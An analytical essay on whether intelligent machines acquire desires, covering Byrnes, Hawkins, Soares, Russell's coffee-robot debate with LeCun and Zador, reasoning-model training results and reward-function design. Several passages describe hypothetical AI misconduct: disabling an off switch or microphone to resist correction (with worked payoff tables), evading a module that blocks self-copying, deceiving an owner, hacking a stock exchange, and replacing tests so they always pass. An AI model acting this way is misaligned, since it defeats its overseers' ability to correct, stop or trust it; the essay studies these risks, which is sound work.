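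A problem with six steps and ten options at each step has 10⁶, or a million, possible lines of thought. A thinker that keeps only the best two options at each step ends up with 2⁶, or 64. It has to rate ten options for every line it is still considering, which takes 10 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32) = 630 ratings.

Suppose that only one of the million lines leads to the solution. If the ratings are no better than chance, the search keeps the right option at each step with probability 0.2, and keeps the right line through all six steps with probability 0.2⁶, or 64 in a million. If the ratings are good enough for the search to keep the right option nine times out of ten, the chance of keeping the right line is 53 per cent. Discarding options shortens the search, but the search is unlikely to succeed unless the ratings are good.

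Whatever produces those ratings is a motive in the broad sense, though it needn't be pleasure or anything else that the system feels.

The argument covers only systems that have to learn strategies from their own thinking, but a language model can also learn them from other people's. A geometry textbook is more likely to add a line to a diagram than to change the subject, so a model that only predicts text can learn to add the line. The textbook reflects habits that people had already found to work. But books mostly contain finished solutions and leave out the dead ends, so it isn't obvious how much such a model could learn from them about searching for a solution. Byrnes himself acknowledged that a machine might manage without rewards, and he didn't want to discourage anyone from thinking hard about that possibility.

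### What reinforcement learning adds to a predictor

Reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of steps before they answer, provide a test of Byrnes's claim. Developers usually start with a model trained to predict text and then use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. If Byrnes is right, this extra training should supply something that prediction couldn't.

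Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this kind of training on mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. They gave each model k attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. This measures how reliable the model is when k is 1, and whether it can find a solution at all when k is large.

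If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose the original model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt, while the trained model solves one of them 60 per cent of the time and never solves the other. With a single attempt, the trained model averages 30 per cent and the original 2 per cent. With 128 attempts, the original averages about 92 per cent and the trained model 50 per cent.

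The real results followed the same pattern. The trained models did better when allowed one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. In one experiment, the success rate for single attempts at the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. To see whether the original models were just guessing well, Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning on 25 school mathematics questions that one of them rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24. On harder competition problems, that model's successful attempts were often long and included checks of its own work.

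This counts against the strong version of Byrnes's argument, in which a system needs reward to learn strategies for thinking. The original models in the mathematics experiments had learned such strategies without this reward training, although they rarely used them successfully. The results fit a weaker version, in which a system can learn a strategy through prediction, and reward makes it use the strategy when it helps.

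But allowing many attempts also gives the original model a lot of help. Someone with an answer key has to pick out the one correct answer from 256 attempts, and a scientist working on an open problem has no answer key. The rating that Byrnes thinks is necessary still happens in these experiments, but outside the model.

By contrast, a small model trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, could solve problems that its original version couldn't solve even with many attempts. This shows that a system can acquire new strategies by prediction alone. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned through reinforcement learning, so the small model was copying strategies that rewards had already selected, much as Lampinen's agents copied an expert's experiments.

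Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning can do more than make existing abilities reliable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that this training can enable a model to do things the original model could not. A curriculum usually starts a learner on easier problems. This plausibly helps because when all attempts at a hard problem fail, they all get a reward of 0, and the learner can't tell which was closest.

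Yue and colleagues also allowed for this possibility, suggesting that the limit might come from poor exploration or from training in which the model never interacts with an environment over many turns. Their models had at most 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so their results don't establish a limit for the far larger systems of 2026. If reinforcement learning does create new strategies, Byrnes's argument becomes stronger, because models would then be learning something from reward that they had not learned from prediction.

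In either case, the model no longer needs rewards after training. It keeps the habits of thought that training rewarded, so by then the motive is part of the model.

### Why people turn tools into agents

Byrnes had two other reasons for losing interest in a tool without rewards. He no longer thought it would be as safe as he had hoped, even if he could assume a good deal about its design. He also thought people wouldn't be satisfied with it. "We want our robots!" he wrote, and he doubted that everyone would agree to do without them unless someone had "rock-solid proof" that agents would cause a catastrophe.

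The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that tools would lose out to agents, partly because a person who has to approve every step is slow and expensive. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in his reply to Karnofsky, using the examples of a car that corrects a skid without the driver's approval and a high-frequency trading program that trades without a broker reviewing its suggestions.

Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent because they could choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations to spend time on. A chess program that examines one position instead of another is taking an action, though only inside the computer. If it can learn which positions are worth examining, it will play better than one that follows a fixed rule. Byrnes makes a similar point about thoughts.

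After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, Gwern went further and compared agency to security flaws in software. On this view, a sufficiently capable system has agency by default, and keeping it out takes hard work.

The economic argument is convincing, but it bears on Persistence, the claim that a system built without goals will stay without them. It doesn't show that a capable tool is impossible. Karnofsky answered a version of this argument in which teams build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He said such teams would be ignoring ordinary caution, and that the remedy was security to stop people from launching unsafe agents. The argument about choosing calculations does bear on Possibility, because a system that answers hard questions has to make those choices well. But it can make them just to answer one question and then stop.

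### Long tasks and behaviour that looks like wanting

In 2023 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out that AI systems at the time were poor at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and showed little sign of wanting anything. He claimed these were more or less the same fact.

Soares used "want" to describe behaviour and made no claim about feelings. A system wants an outcome, in this sense, if it brings it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

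A long task in the real world involves many unexpected obstacles. A system that switched targets at each one would rarely reach its original target, so a system that succeeds must keep returning to the same one. Soares admitted that this seemed almost true by definition. He added that the target might not be the one the system's makers intended.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that there are two kinds of wanting. If a system can say which action would produce the most X, and can do the same equally well for Y, its user can change what it "wants" by changing the question. Arguments that AI is dangerous usually depend on people being unable to do that. Soares's definition therefore covers both a goal given as input and a standing goal, and a system's success at a long task doesn't show which of them it has.

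Soares had also argued that nobody can write out a complete plan for a long task in advance. A biologist who plans ten experiments, each with ten possible results, would need a plan with ten billion branches. But as another critic pointed out, the biologist can ask the system again after each result, which takes ten questions in all.

The goal belongs to whoever keeps asking the model questions, such as the biologist. A short program could ask them instead, and many AI products now work roughly this way. The model and the program together then keep steering towards a target as obstacles arise, so together they want something in Soares's sense, even if the model handles each question as a separate request.

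Even a system that wants something in this sense may want it only within narrow limits. A chess program reaches checkmate against all sorts of defences, which looks like wanting to win, but it does nothing if its opponent tips over the board.

One critic of Soares estimated a 70 per cent chance that, by 1 December 2025, AI could write novels good enough to win at least half of blind comparisons with novels picked at random from an American bookshop. If so, he gave an 85 per cent chance that a system about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Together, these estimates imply about a 60 per cent chance that such a system could do it by that date.

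The date has passed without a clear result. No blind contest seems to have settled the question about novels, and the two sides never agreed on a test for "tool-like", a term they both relied on. The critic had offered to work one out, but someone replied that this would take many scientific insights.

The length of tasks is easier to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. By May 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, more than 250 times as long. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

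So Soares's remark about long tasks is out of date, at least for the mostly software-related work that METR tests. If he is right, models should also want things more, in his sense of wanting. In one respect they must, because a system that completes a day's programming has to keep returning to the same target after failed tests and error messages. But METR measures whether a model finishes the job, which doesn't show what the model would do if someone changed the job halfway through.

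### Capable agents need models, but models don't need goals

Soares argues that success at long tasks implies something like desire. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that such success also requires knowledge of the world.

In their proof, the world has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in and can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal, which consists of up to n smaller goals in a set order, or of a choice between several such sequences. Suppose that for every goal of this kind, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Then an observer who knows only which actions the agent chooses for which goals can work out the probabilities in T. If P is the true probability of some transition, the observer's error is at most

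√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with P = 0.5 and an optimal agent (δ = 0), goals of up to 51 steps are enough to reduce the error to 0.1. Reducing it to 0.01 takes goals of up to 5,001 steps. If the agent is only half as successful as the optimal one, goals of up to 51 steps give an error of at most 0.14.

The observer learns this by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a door in the corridor sometimes sticks. The agent can succeed by pressing a green button and then opening the door more than 30 times in 50 tries, or by pressing a red button and then opening it at most 30 times. A capable agent presses green if the door opens more than about six times in ten. The observer can narrow down how often the door sticks by changing the threshold and watching which button the agent presses.

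Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of random movement. With more data, they could handle longer goals, and the models that the researchers recovered from them became more accurate, even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

They also prove that an agent concerned only with the next state doesn't need such a model, so the requirement comes from pursuing goals over several steps. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to worlds the agent can see only in part, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a model.

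A system can have a good world model without having goals, and the theorem does not imply otherwise. A table of T for the four rooms, for example, is a perfect world model, and it does nothing. Richens and colleagues describe how a model, a goal and a policy are related. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal. An observer can often infer a goal from a policy and a model, and their theorem shows how to recover a model from a policy and its goals. Each calculation starts with two of the three, so a model alone does not determine a goal or a policy.

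The theorem doesn't require standing goals either. It defines an agent as a function that takes a history and a goal as inputs and returns an action. The observer gives the same agent many different goals, and an agent that kept pursuing the previous one would do badly. If anything, this is a reason to expect a capable agent to be good at dropping goals. The theorem doesn't rule out a standing goal that never affected the agent's behaviour on these tasks.

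### When a local goal becomes a standing one

A defender of Hawkins can accept that hard thinking needs a way to rate thoughts, and reply that it only needs to rate them by whether they help answer the question. That goal is local and is given as input with the question. A chess program, for example, can rate positions without having any goal beyond the current game.

People can drop goals too. In the debate over Soares's claim, one participant compared many human desires to an apple-pie business that opens when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't, without anyone fighting to keep it open. Someone replied that the owner still wants money and status the whole time. That seems right about people, whose temporary goals usually serve more lasting ones. But a machine that answers questions doesn't need lasting goals of its own, because the people asking the questions already have them.

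Adding a stored line of text, a timer and permission to act would be enough to give the road system a standing goal. It could store the instruction "keep the drive from Lyon to Nice short", run its calculation again every minute, and close junctions or change traffic lights as needed. Each calculation could be the same as before.

A local goal can also extend beyond the answer to the user's behaviour if the system starts to rate answers by their effects. An answer about the best treatment for an illness might score well because it is correct, or because of what the patient will do after reading it. Yudkowsky warned that a planner scored only on how good the final outcome was might give a false answer if believing it led the user to a good outcome.

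Training could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Training strengthens habits that help with a single problem when each reward depends only on whether one answer is right. If rewards depend on results over weeks or across many conversations, it may also strengthen the habit of pursuing the same goal from one conversation to the next.

A machine that works on a proof for three weeks keeps the same goal throughout, and more computing power, more data and no interruptions would help it reach that goal. Karnofsky's tool treats its data as fixed and displays anything else it needs as a suggestion. If the machine can instead get what it needs itself, then during those three weeks its local goal could lead to much the same behaviour as a standing one.

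## What happens when a goal is attached to a world model

Hawkins and Byrnes both think that intelligence and goals are distinct, and both expect people to give their machines goals, since a construction robot without a goal won't build anything. They disagree about how hard it is to install one. Hawkins treats it as ordinary engineering, like fitting a car with automatic brakes. Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to do it, and that building a machine that learns the way the neocortex does before solving this problem could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. So even if Hawkins is right that a map has no desires, a machine with a map and a goal may still be dangerous.

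### The world model proposes and the Judge decides

Byrnes turns Hawkins's dialogue about the food and the tigers into a design for a machine. A world model proposes plans, a second component called the Judge rates them, and the machine drops the ones with bad ratings. He thinks the steering subsystem does most of the judging in the brain.

The difficulty is deciding what to put in the Judge. Byrnes assumes a fairly simple program that people write by hand. He argues against using an intelligent machine that understands the world, because it would need motives of its own, which somebody would then have to install.

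A simple program can't follow a complicated plan, though. Suppose a robot has to build the infrastructure for a colony on Mars. It needs a machine that makes oxygen, the machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant, but there isn't any. The robot has to brainstorm, and the Judge has to favour ideas that might lead to a lubricant, even though it has no concept of a lubricant.

Byrnes answers that the Judge stores which patterns in the world model are good, working backwards from the goal. It starts with a rule that rates the colony as good (he doesn't know how anyone would write this rule). When the world model produces a plan in which an oxygen machine helps to create the colony, the Judge records that the pattern for "oxygen machine" is probably good too. It then does the same for the gear and the lubricant. If the colony is worth 1 and each link passes back nine-tenths of the value,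 the oxygen machine is worth 0.9, the gear 0.81 and the lubricant about 0.73. The Judge now rates an idea for making lubricant above an idea for lying in the sun, although both patterns are meaningless to it. Byrnes believes that the human brain has a mechanism like this, and that a machine without one would have great trouble finding sensible instrumental goals.

### Two ways to end up with the wrong goal

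The Judge's rule may not match what its makers meant. Byrnes imagines a machine that runs a company. The shareholders' lawyers insist that its Judge contain a single rule, that a higher share price is good. The machine makes good business decisions for a year or two while it keeps learning. Eventually it works out how to hack the stock exchange's computers and set the company's share price to infinity, and it secretly prepares to kill anyone who could undo this.

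Byrnes asks anyone who considers this result predictable which goal they would use instead, and how they would write it as code. A simple Judge can only roughly approximate what people want, and a machine that pursues the approximation may do something very different. This already happens on a small scale. Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* (2025) gives the example of a program that earns points when its code passes a set of tests, and that can get a high score by replacing the tests with ones that always pass.

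The other failure is that the memorised values diverge from the rule. Even if the rule is perfect, the machine chooses its plans by the memorised values, which can be wrong about a plan unlike any it has tried. The rule corrects them only after the plan has been carried out, which is too late if the plan was to copy the machine onto other computers or to rewrite the rule.

Byrnes's favourite example of drift is Hawkins himself. *A Thousand Brains* has a subsection on how the neocortex can thwart the old brain, which Hawkins supports. An engineer who had written the old brain's rules would find her machine planning to get round them. Byrnes finds it remarkable that Hawkins makes such plans yet sees no danger in giving machines a motivation system like the old brain.

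The comparison is fair, though someone who refuses cake may only be predicting how her old brain will react later. Refusing an addictive drug is a clearer example, because the inborn reward system would rate the drug highly, but the person has learned to rate it badly and acts on that judgment. Some people with an opioid addiction take naltrexone, which in effect changes the reward system to match what they have learned. This is admirable in a person, but it would be alarming if a machine did the same while its makers were relying on the rule.

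The obvious remedy for each failure makes the other worse. If the machine keeps correcting its memorised values, they come to fit the rule too closely, including its mistakes. For instance, when human feedback is part of the rule, the machine may learn to force people to give good feedback. If engineers stop the corrections early, the machine has to apply half-finished values to new situations. Byrnes calls the first failure over-sculpting and the second under-sculpting, and has no elegant way to avoid both.

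### Could the Judge be more sophisticated?

Byrnes put his case to Hawkins's followers in *My "Thousand Brains" book review*, a thread on the forum of Hawkins's company, Numenta. One participant thought the machine in charge of the company should have many goals, as animals do. Its Judge could reward a high share price and penalise lawsuits. Animals' rewards draw on several senses at once, which makes them harder to fool. Using many goals seems sensible and would close some loopholes, but a machine could also avoid lawsuits by hiding what it had done.

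The same participant expected the FBI to have intelligent machines that would stop a rogue one. Byrnes asked what code should go into the FBI machine's Judge. The participant suggested rewarding the machine for each rogue AI it caught. A machine with that reward would do best in a world full of rogue AIs, and the participant admitted that the reward had much the same problem as the share price.

Another commenter rejected the assumption that the Judge must be simple, and proposed a complicated neural network that would learn mainly to recognise patterns and so wouldn't need motives. Systems such as AlphaFold make this plausible, because they learned a great deal without apparent motives. The regress that worried Byrnes therefore isn't inevitable. Byrnes replied that he was open-minded and had kept the design simple for readers new to the subject. But he didn't know how to train such a network,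 and asked whether someone should show it 5,000 examples of a machine accepting correction and 5,000 of a machine resisting it.

The Judge's accuracy is also a problem, because a planner looks for plans that the Judge rates highly and so will tend to find the Judge's mistakes. If the Judge wrongly approves one bad plan in a thousand, a planner that tries a million bad plans will find about a thousand that pass.

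A Judge could also learn from its owner as it went along. Byrnes considered a remote control with a "good" button and a "bad" button. A robot that learned from the "good" button might come to value its owner's approval, its owner pressing the button, or just the button being pressed. Training doesn't distinguish between these as long as they occur together. But a robot that valued only the button being pressed might kill its owner and press it itself. One that valued its owner pressing the button might force him to, and one that valued his approval might deceive him when it could get away with it. Byrnes thought the buttons were promising only if researchers could look inside the robot's network and see which of these it had learned to value.

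### Hawkins's two improbabilities

Hawkins compares the worry over misaligned goals to the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water when he wants it to stop. The fear is that an intelligent machine might likewise do what someone asked and then treat the order to stop as an obstacle. He replies that this would require two improbable things. The machine would have to accept the first request but ignore later ones, and it would need enough resources to defeat every human attempt to stop it.

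He asks why anyone would design a machine that ignores every request after the first. Byrnes answers that nobody would have to design it that way. Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, and it sees its owner coming to ask for tea instead. Its world model predicts that if the robot hears the new order, it will want only to fetch tea, and the coffee will never arrive. The Judge still rates plans by whether the coffee arrives, so it rejects the plan of listening to the owner. The world model then generates a plan to switch off the microphone, and the Judge accepts it because the coffee is predicted to arrive.

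So the first event isn't improbable for a machine that plans ahead to achieve a fixed goal. It is much less likely if the goal is to do whatever the owner wants. Someone on the Numenta forum pointed out that if a robot is rewarded for pleasing him, its goal doesn't change when he asks for tea instead of coffee. Byrnes agreed that this goal had none of the obvious problems, and said that finding a good way to give it to a robot would be a giant leap forward. The road system is safe for a different reason. It discards each destination once it has answered, and it makes no plans about the next request.

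Hawkins would also build in safeguards. Byrnes supports them, particularly while a machine is still learning and might do damage by accident. He gives the example of a module that detects when a machine is copying its own code and blocks the operation. But if the machine has a reason to copy itself and is much more intelligent than the module, it will look for a way around it. The module is secure only if the machine wants it there, so somebody has to give the machine that motive.

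Hawkins's second point is stronger. He says that to stop people from intervening, a machine would need to control most of the world's communications, production and transport, or have something like nuclear weapons to use for blackmail. People already guard against this danger from one another, for example by requiring more than one person to launch a nuclear missile. A robot can ignore a request for tea by controlling only its own microphone, and its owner can still unplug it. Causing a catastrophe takes far more ability. Byrnes describes how a machine might do it, by spreading copies of itself across the internet and paying freelancers who don't know what they are helping to make. His scenario is a possibility and isn't evidence that this would happen. But the precautions Hawkins cites are against people, who can't copy themselves. How well they would work against machines depends on how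 capable the machines become and how much access people give them.

### The coffee robot in numbers

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records a 2019 Facebook argument among researchers about the same robot. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had published an article arguing that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. They wrote that intelligence doesn't produce that drive any more than horns do.

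The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered with a toy problem defined by states, actions and rewards. A robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the best policy includes pressing the button, although nobody gave the robot hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

A milder version, in which the robot can disable its own off switch, shows how the argument works. Let v be the value of the coffee, p the chance that someone switches the robot off before it delivers, c the cost of disabling the switch and k the penalty the robot expects for doing so. Leaving the switch alone is worth (1 − p)v, and disabling it is worth v − c − k. The robot therefore does better by disabling the switch whenever

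pv > c + k

With v = 1, p = 0.1, c = 0.01 and no penalty, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.90 and disabling it is worth 0.99. A penalty of 0.2 makes leaving it alone the better choice. The table shows the effects of other changes.

| Situation | Leave the switch alone | Disable it | Better for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coffee, no penalty | 0.90 | 0.99 | Disable |
| One coffee, penalty of 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.79 | Leave |
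| Same penalty, but only a 40% chance of getting caught | 0.90 | 0.91 | Disable |
| Same penalty, certain to be caught, coffee worth 3 | 2.70 | 2.79 | Disable |
| Same penalty, a coffee every day for a year | 9.00 | 364.79 | Disable |
| Coffee already delivered, no penalty | 0 | −0.01 | Leave |

In the row for a whole year, the robot faces a 10 per cent chance each day that someone switches it off for good. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect to deliver only about nine coffees over the year. This is why a standing goal is much more dangerous than a single request.

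Russell claimed that his result holds however small the chance of being switched off. That is true only if disabling the switch doesn't reduce the robot's reward. If a robot with one coffee to fetch gains 1 point for fetching it and loses 0.01 for disabling the switch, it would leave the switch alone unless the chance of being switched off was above 1 per cent.

### What LeCun and Zador replied

LeCun pointed out that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has brought the coffee. The last row of the table supports this, but only for a goal that ends.

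His main reply was that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. Cars without brakes would also kill people, he said, but nobody builds them. The penalty of 0.2 is such a safeguard, and it works, which shows that a goal doesn't inevitably lead a machine to resist being switched off. But the penalty has to grow with the value of the goal, and it covers only what the programmers thought of. If locking the kitchen door reduced the value of the robot's plan by 0.03 and carried no penalty, the plan would be worth 0.97, and the robot would lock the door.

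The penalty also applies only if someone finds out. Byrnes argues in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying if only detected lies can trigger it, even though the first sounds like a good idea and the second sounds like a bad one.

LeCun also said that people could add new terms to the objective when something went wrong, citing Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that the example supported his own argument, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both had a point. Facebook did correct the mistake, but its software made no plans to prevent the correction. A machine that plans ahead might treat a new term in its objective as the coffee robot treats an order for tea.

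Zador questioned whether attacking the human was the best solution, since people might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. In the formula, this means that c may be much larger than 0.01, and if it is above 0.1 the robot should leave the switch alone. Russell answered that he had defined the problem and Zador was changing it, which he compared to denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. Russell was right about the mathematics, but a toy problem can't show how large c would be for a real machine. Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. This helps less than he thought because, as Russell pointed out, people are also trying to avoid a machine that nobody can switch off.

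LeCun also thought that instrumental goals were much weaker than built-in ones, but Bostrom gives a reason to doubt that this matters. He avoids calling instrumental goals "drives" because the word suggests an inner urge. People have no drive to fill out tax returns, but doing so serves many of their goals. The robot likewise needs no strong feelings about its switch if it can calculate that 0.99 is higher than 0.90.

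Russell proposed that we stop giving machines objectives that they treat as certain. Suppose the robot thinks that fetching the coffee has a 10 per cent chance of doing harm worth −1, perhaps because the cup is someone else's, and that people will switch it off exactly when it would do harm. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 0.90, since the robot either does good or does nothing. Disabling it is worth 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.79. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone without any penalty, as long as it believes that people have good reasons for using it.

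Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, tried to summarise the dispute. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not take such a risk with human survival. LeCun proposed that if machines became clever enough to foil attempts to set their objectives, equally powerful machines could set the objectives instead. He compared this to training one network to judge another's output. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased and that training a network against a fixed judge doesn't work, which is the same difficulty as with the sophisticated Judge discussed earlier.

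By the end, LeCun thought he and Russell might agree that nobody can foresee all the effects of a fixed objective, so people must be able to change objectives and must do so when bad effects appear. He still saw little risk that anyone would accidentally build a system that was both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct.

### What the debate left out

Alex Turner, who was trying to prove theorems about instrumental convergence when the debate took place, later reviewed it and called it "really, really confused". He thought the participants should have argued about how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, or that training would produce a machine that seeks power, given a particular environment and some view about which objectives the machine might have. Those probabilities can't be established by one example of a robot disabling its off switch, or by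 one safeguard that stops it.

He has since also warned against assuming that a reward function specifies a system's goal. He thinks rewards during training shape what goes on inside the system, but the system need not end up trying to get more of them. The table shows the best choice for a robot that maximises its score, but a robot that learned from the same scores might never calculate it. LeCun had similarly said that developers trained the AI of 2019 to meet an objective, and that it then did its task without regard to that objective.

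Another writer tried to improve on LeCun's defence by asking what kind of robot could fetch coffee. A simple machine with a cup holder has too little knowledge to be much of a threat. A general-purpose servant has to infer that "fetch the coffee" doesn't mean freezing it first or turning the building into a coffee pot. Perhaps the same ability would also let it infer that it shouldn't kill anyone on the way.

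This idea is attractive, but it fits poorly with Hawkins's account. On that account, the knowledge that people don't want to die is part of the map, and a map gives a machine no reason to care. The knowledge helps only if the machine's goal is already to do what people mean, which would mean someone had given it a good goal.

Both sides nevertheless accept that the argument applies only to systems with goals. Russell aimed it at systems that optimise a fixed objective. Bostrom's thesis is about agents with final goals, and in his account an agent has a reason to preserve itself when its goal extends some way into the future. A world model on its own has no goal. If v is 0, the robot gains nothing by disabling its switch, however well it understands what the switch does. Instrumental convergence is therefore compatible with Hawkins's claim that a map has no desires, but it counts against his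 further claim that a machine will want only what its makers put into it, since nobody put in the wish to disable the switch.

### Byrnes's search for a better reward function

Since 2025, Byrnes has worked mainly on what to put in the Judge, or in reinforcement learning terms, on the reward function. The reward function is a tiny part of the code but has an enormous influence. A program like AlphaZero, which becomes superb at winning a board game when it gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, would become superb at losing if the programmers swapped the signs. Yet he estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically has only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be. He considers the proposals of Hawkins and LeCun fundamentally doomed, but gives them credit for having proposals at all.

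In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that planning and reinforcement learning find whatever actions best achieve an objective, and so are ruthless unless programmers prevent it. A system with the objective "it's good if the human is happy" would have a reason to drug the human by force. His evidence is that researchers in the 2010s repeatedly saw such systems exploit loopholes in their objectives. That supports his view of the algorithms, but those systems mostly played games, and nobody has yet built the brain-like machine he has in mind.

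Most reward functions depend only on what a machine visibly does, so they can't penalise what nobody sees. Byrnes thinks human compassion works differently, because people's inborn rewards respond to their thoughts as well as their actions. He imagines that an all-powerful being will buy his wife a bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a planet of happy aliens, so far away that nobody will ever know. He would refuse, because merely thinking about the aliens' suffering would be unpleasant. To copy this in a machine, engineers would need a way to read its thoughts and feed the result into its reward.

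He also wants machines to have preferences about how they get things done. A machine could rate each plan on how many paperclips there will be at the end and on whether humans remain in control throughout. The second test needs to cover the whole plan, because a machine that checked only whether humans ended up in control could seize power now and hand it back later.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) applies these ideas to two human drives, which Byrnes calls Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy. Byrnes fears that this drive on its own would produce a machine that strapped everyone to tables and gave them heroin. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to believe that other people think well of you, and it can grow into pride in being honest or helpful. Pride doesn't have to aim at any result. For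 example, people can care how they would look to a cartoon character, even though they can't brainwash the character into admiring them.

But perhaps people are honest largely because they might get caught, in which case the drive would fail in a machine far more powerful than anyone who could catch it. Byrnes argued both sides and concluded that pride can survive such an imbalance of power, but only under certain conditions. The two drives also have to be in balance. If sympathy is too strong, the machine pursues happiness ruthlessly, and if it is too weak, it has no effect. He infers that some strength in between must work, but doesn't know what it is.

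In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes describes two general plans, one that plants good desires directly in a machine and one that borrows from human social instincts. He says that both have severe problems that may have no solution. In the title of a July 2026 piece, he calls reinforcement learning and search "a terrifying way to build AGI".

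## Whether language models have acquired desires

Unlike the hypothetical coffee robot, language models exist, and researchers have tested them for signs of desires. They are the closest thing so far to a test of Hawkins's claim. A developer first trains a network to predict text, which gives it a great deal of knowledge, then trains it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Hawkins thinks such networks work very differently from a neocortex, but a network that has learned medicine and law from text is still a fair test of whether something can have that much knowledge without having desires.

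### Machines that never had to survive

Some people expect machines to lack desires because machines didn't evolve. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and calls goals "extraneous to the intelligence itself". He attributes despots and serial killers to natural selection, which shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in humans. He finds it telling that few technological prophets imagine artificial intelligence developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone.

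LeCun and Zador made much the same case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the Scientific American article behind their dispute with Russell. They wrote that animals have survival instincts because they had to survive, whereas AI systems never went through natural selection. Orangutans and Asian elephants are both intelligent, they noted, but orangutans live mostly alone and female elephants cooperate in close groups without clear hierarchies, while males of both species sometimes fight over females. They concluded that seeking dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper on natural selection and AI, summarises this position as the view that people might have reason to fear an intelligence that evolved in a distant galaxy, but not one that they built.

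The comparison between species is decent evidence that intelligence doesn't produce a wish to dominate. But like Hawkins's hummingbird example, it can't show that an intelligent thing could lack desires. The argument also rules out only one source of motives, natural selection. Training is an obvious candidate for another, because it also keeps whatever works.

Pinker was relaxed partly because he expected slow progress, with "humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage". His confidence that people would have time to add safeguards depends on that forecast, but the argument about goals doesn't.

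The engineer Eric Drexler compares training with evolution in *The Resource Frame*, an essay of November 2025 that he revised in January 2026. Evolution selected whole organisms, and those that failed to maintain themselves left no descendants, so survival comes first for animals. Training instead adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors on some task, and developers choose between designs, methods and data by how useful the results are. Neither process rewards a network for its own survival. It may also be unclear what would survive, since a single product can use dozens of models, each only briefly.

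Drexler calls the result "responsive agency", meaning that the system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role and doesn't start anything by itself. The road system works this way. Drexler compares AI systems to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing. He worries less about machines that fight for survival than about machines that please people in harmful ways, as some social media feeds already do.

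The comparison with breeding partly counts against him. A sheepdog wants to round up sheep, and shepherds favoured such dogs because they are more useful than dogs that need an order for every step. Selecting for usefulness can therefore select for a motive, when the motive makes the animal useful. The parallel isn't exact, because shepherds started with descendants of wolves, which already had a drive to hunt, while a network starts with no drives.

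Drexler also admits that language models can pick up motives in another way, which he calls the "mimicry channel". They learn from text by people who want to stay alive, gain power and carry out long plans, and they can reproduce those patterns when the context calls for them. He thinks these patterns are easier to change than an animal's drives. He calls them "contingent" agency because they come from particular choices about training and design, whereas evolution organised the whole animal around "foundational" agency. He also lists reinforcement learning as a source of contingent agency.

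Drexler claims that survival drives don't appear by default, and that people can build highly capable systems that remain steerable. He doesn't claim that AI systems never pursue goals, that instrumental convergence is wrong or that AI is safe. He argues that the burden of proof is therefore on the pessimists, because their argument requires dangerous agency to appear in *every* sufficiently capable system, whereas his requires only that some systems lack it. This is correct for Possibility, but it offers little reassurance about the systems that companies sell, which could contain any amount of contingent agency.

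### A model that can play anyone

After the first stage of training, a language model can continue almost any text. It can continue a miser's letter and then a saint's without any change to its parameters. To do this well, it has to represent what each of them wants.

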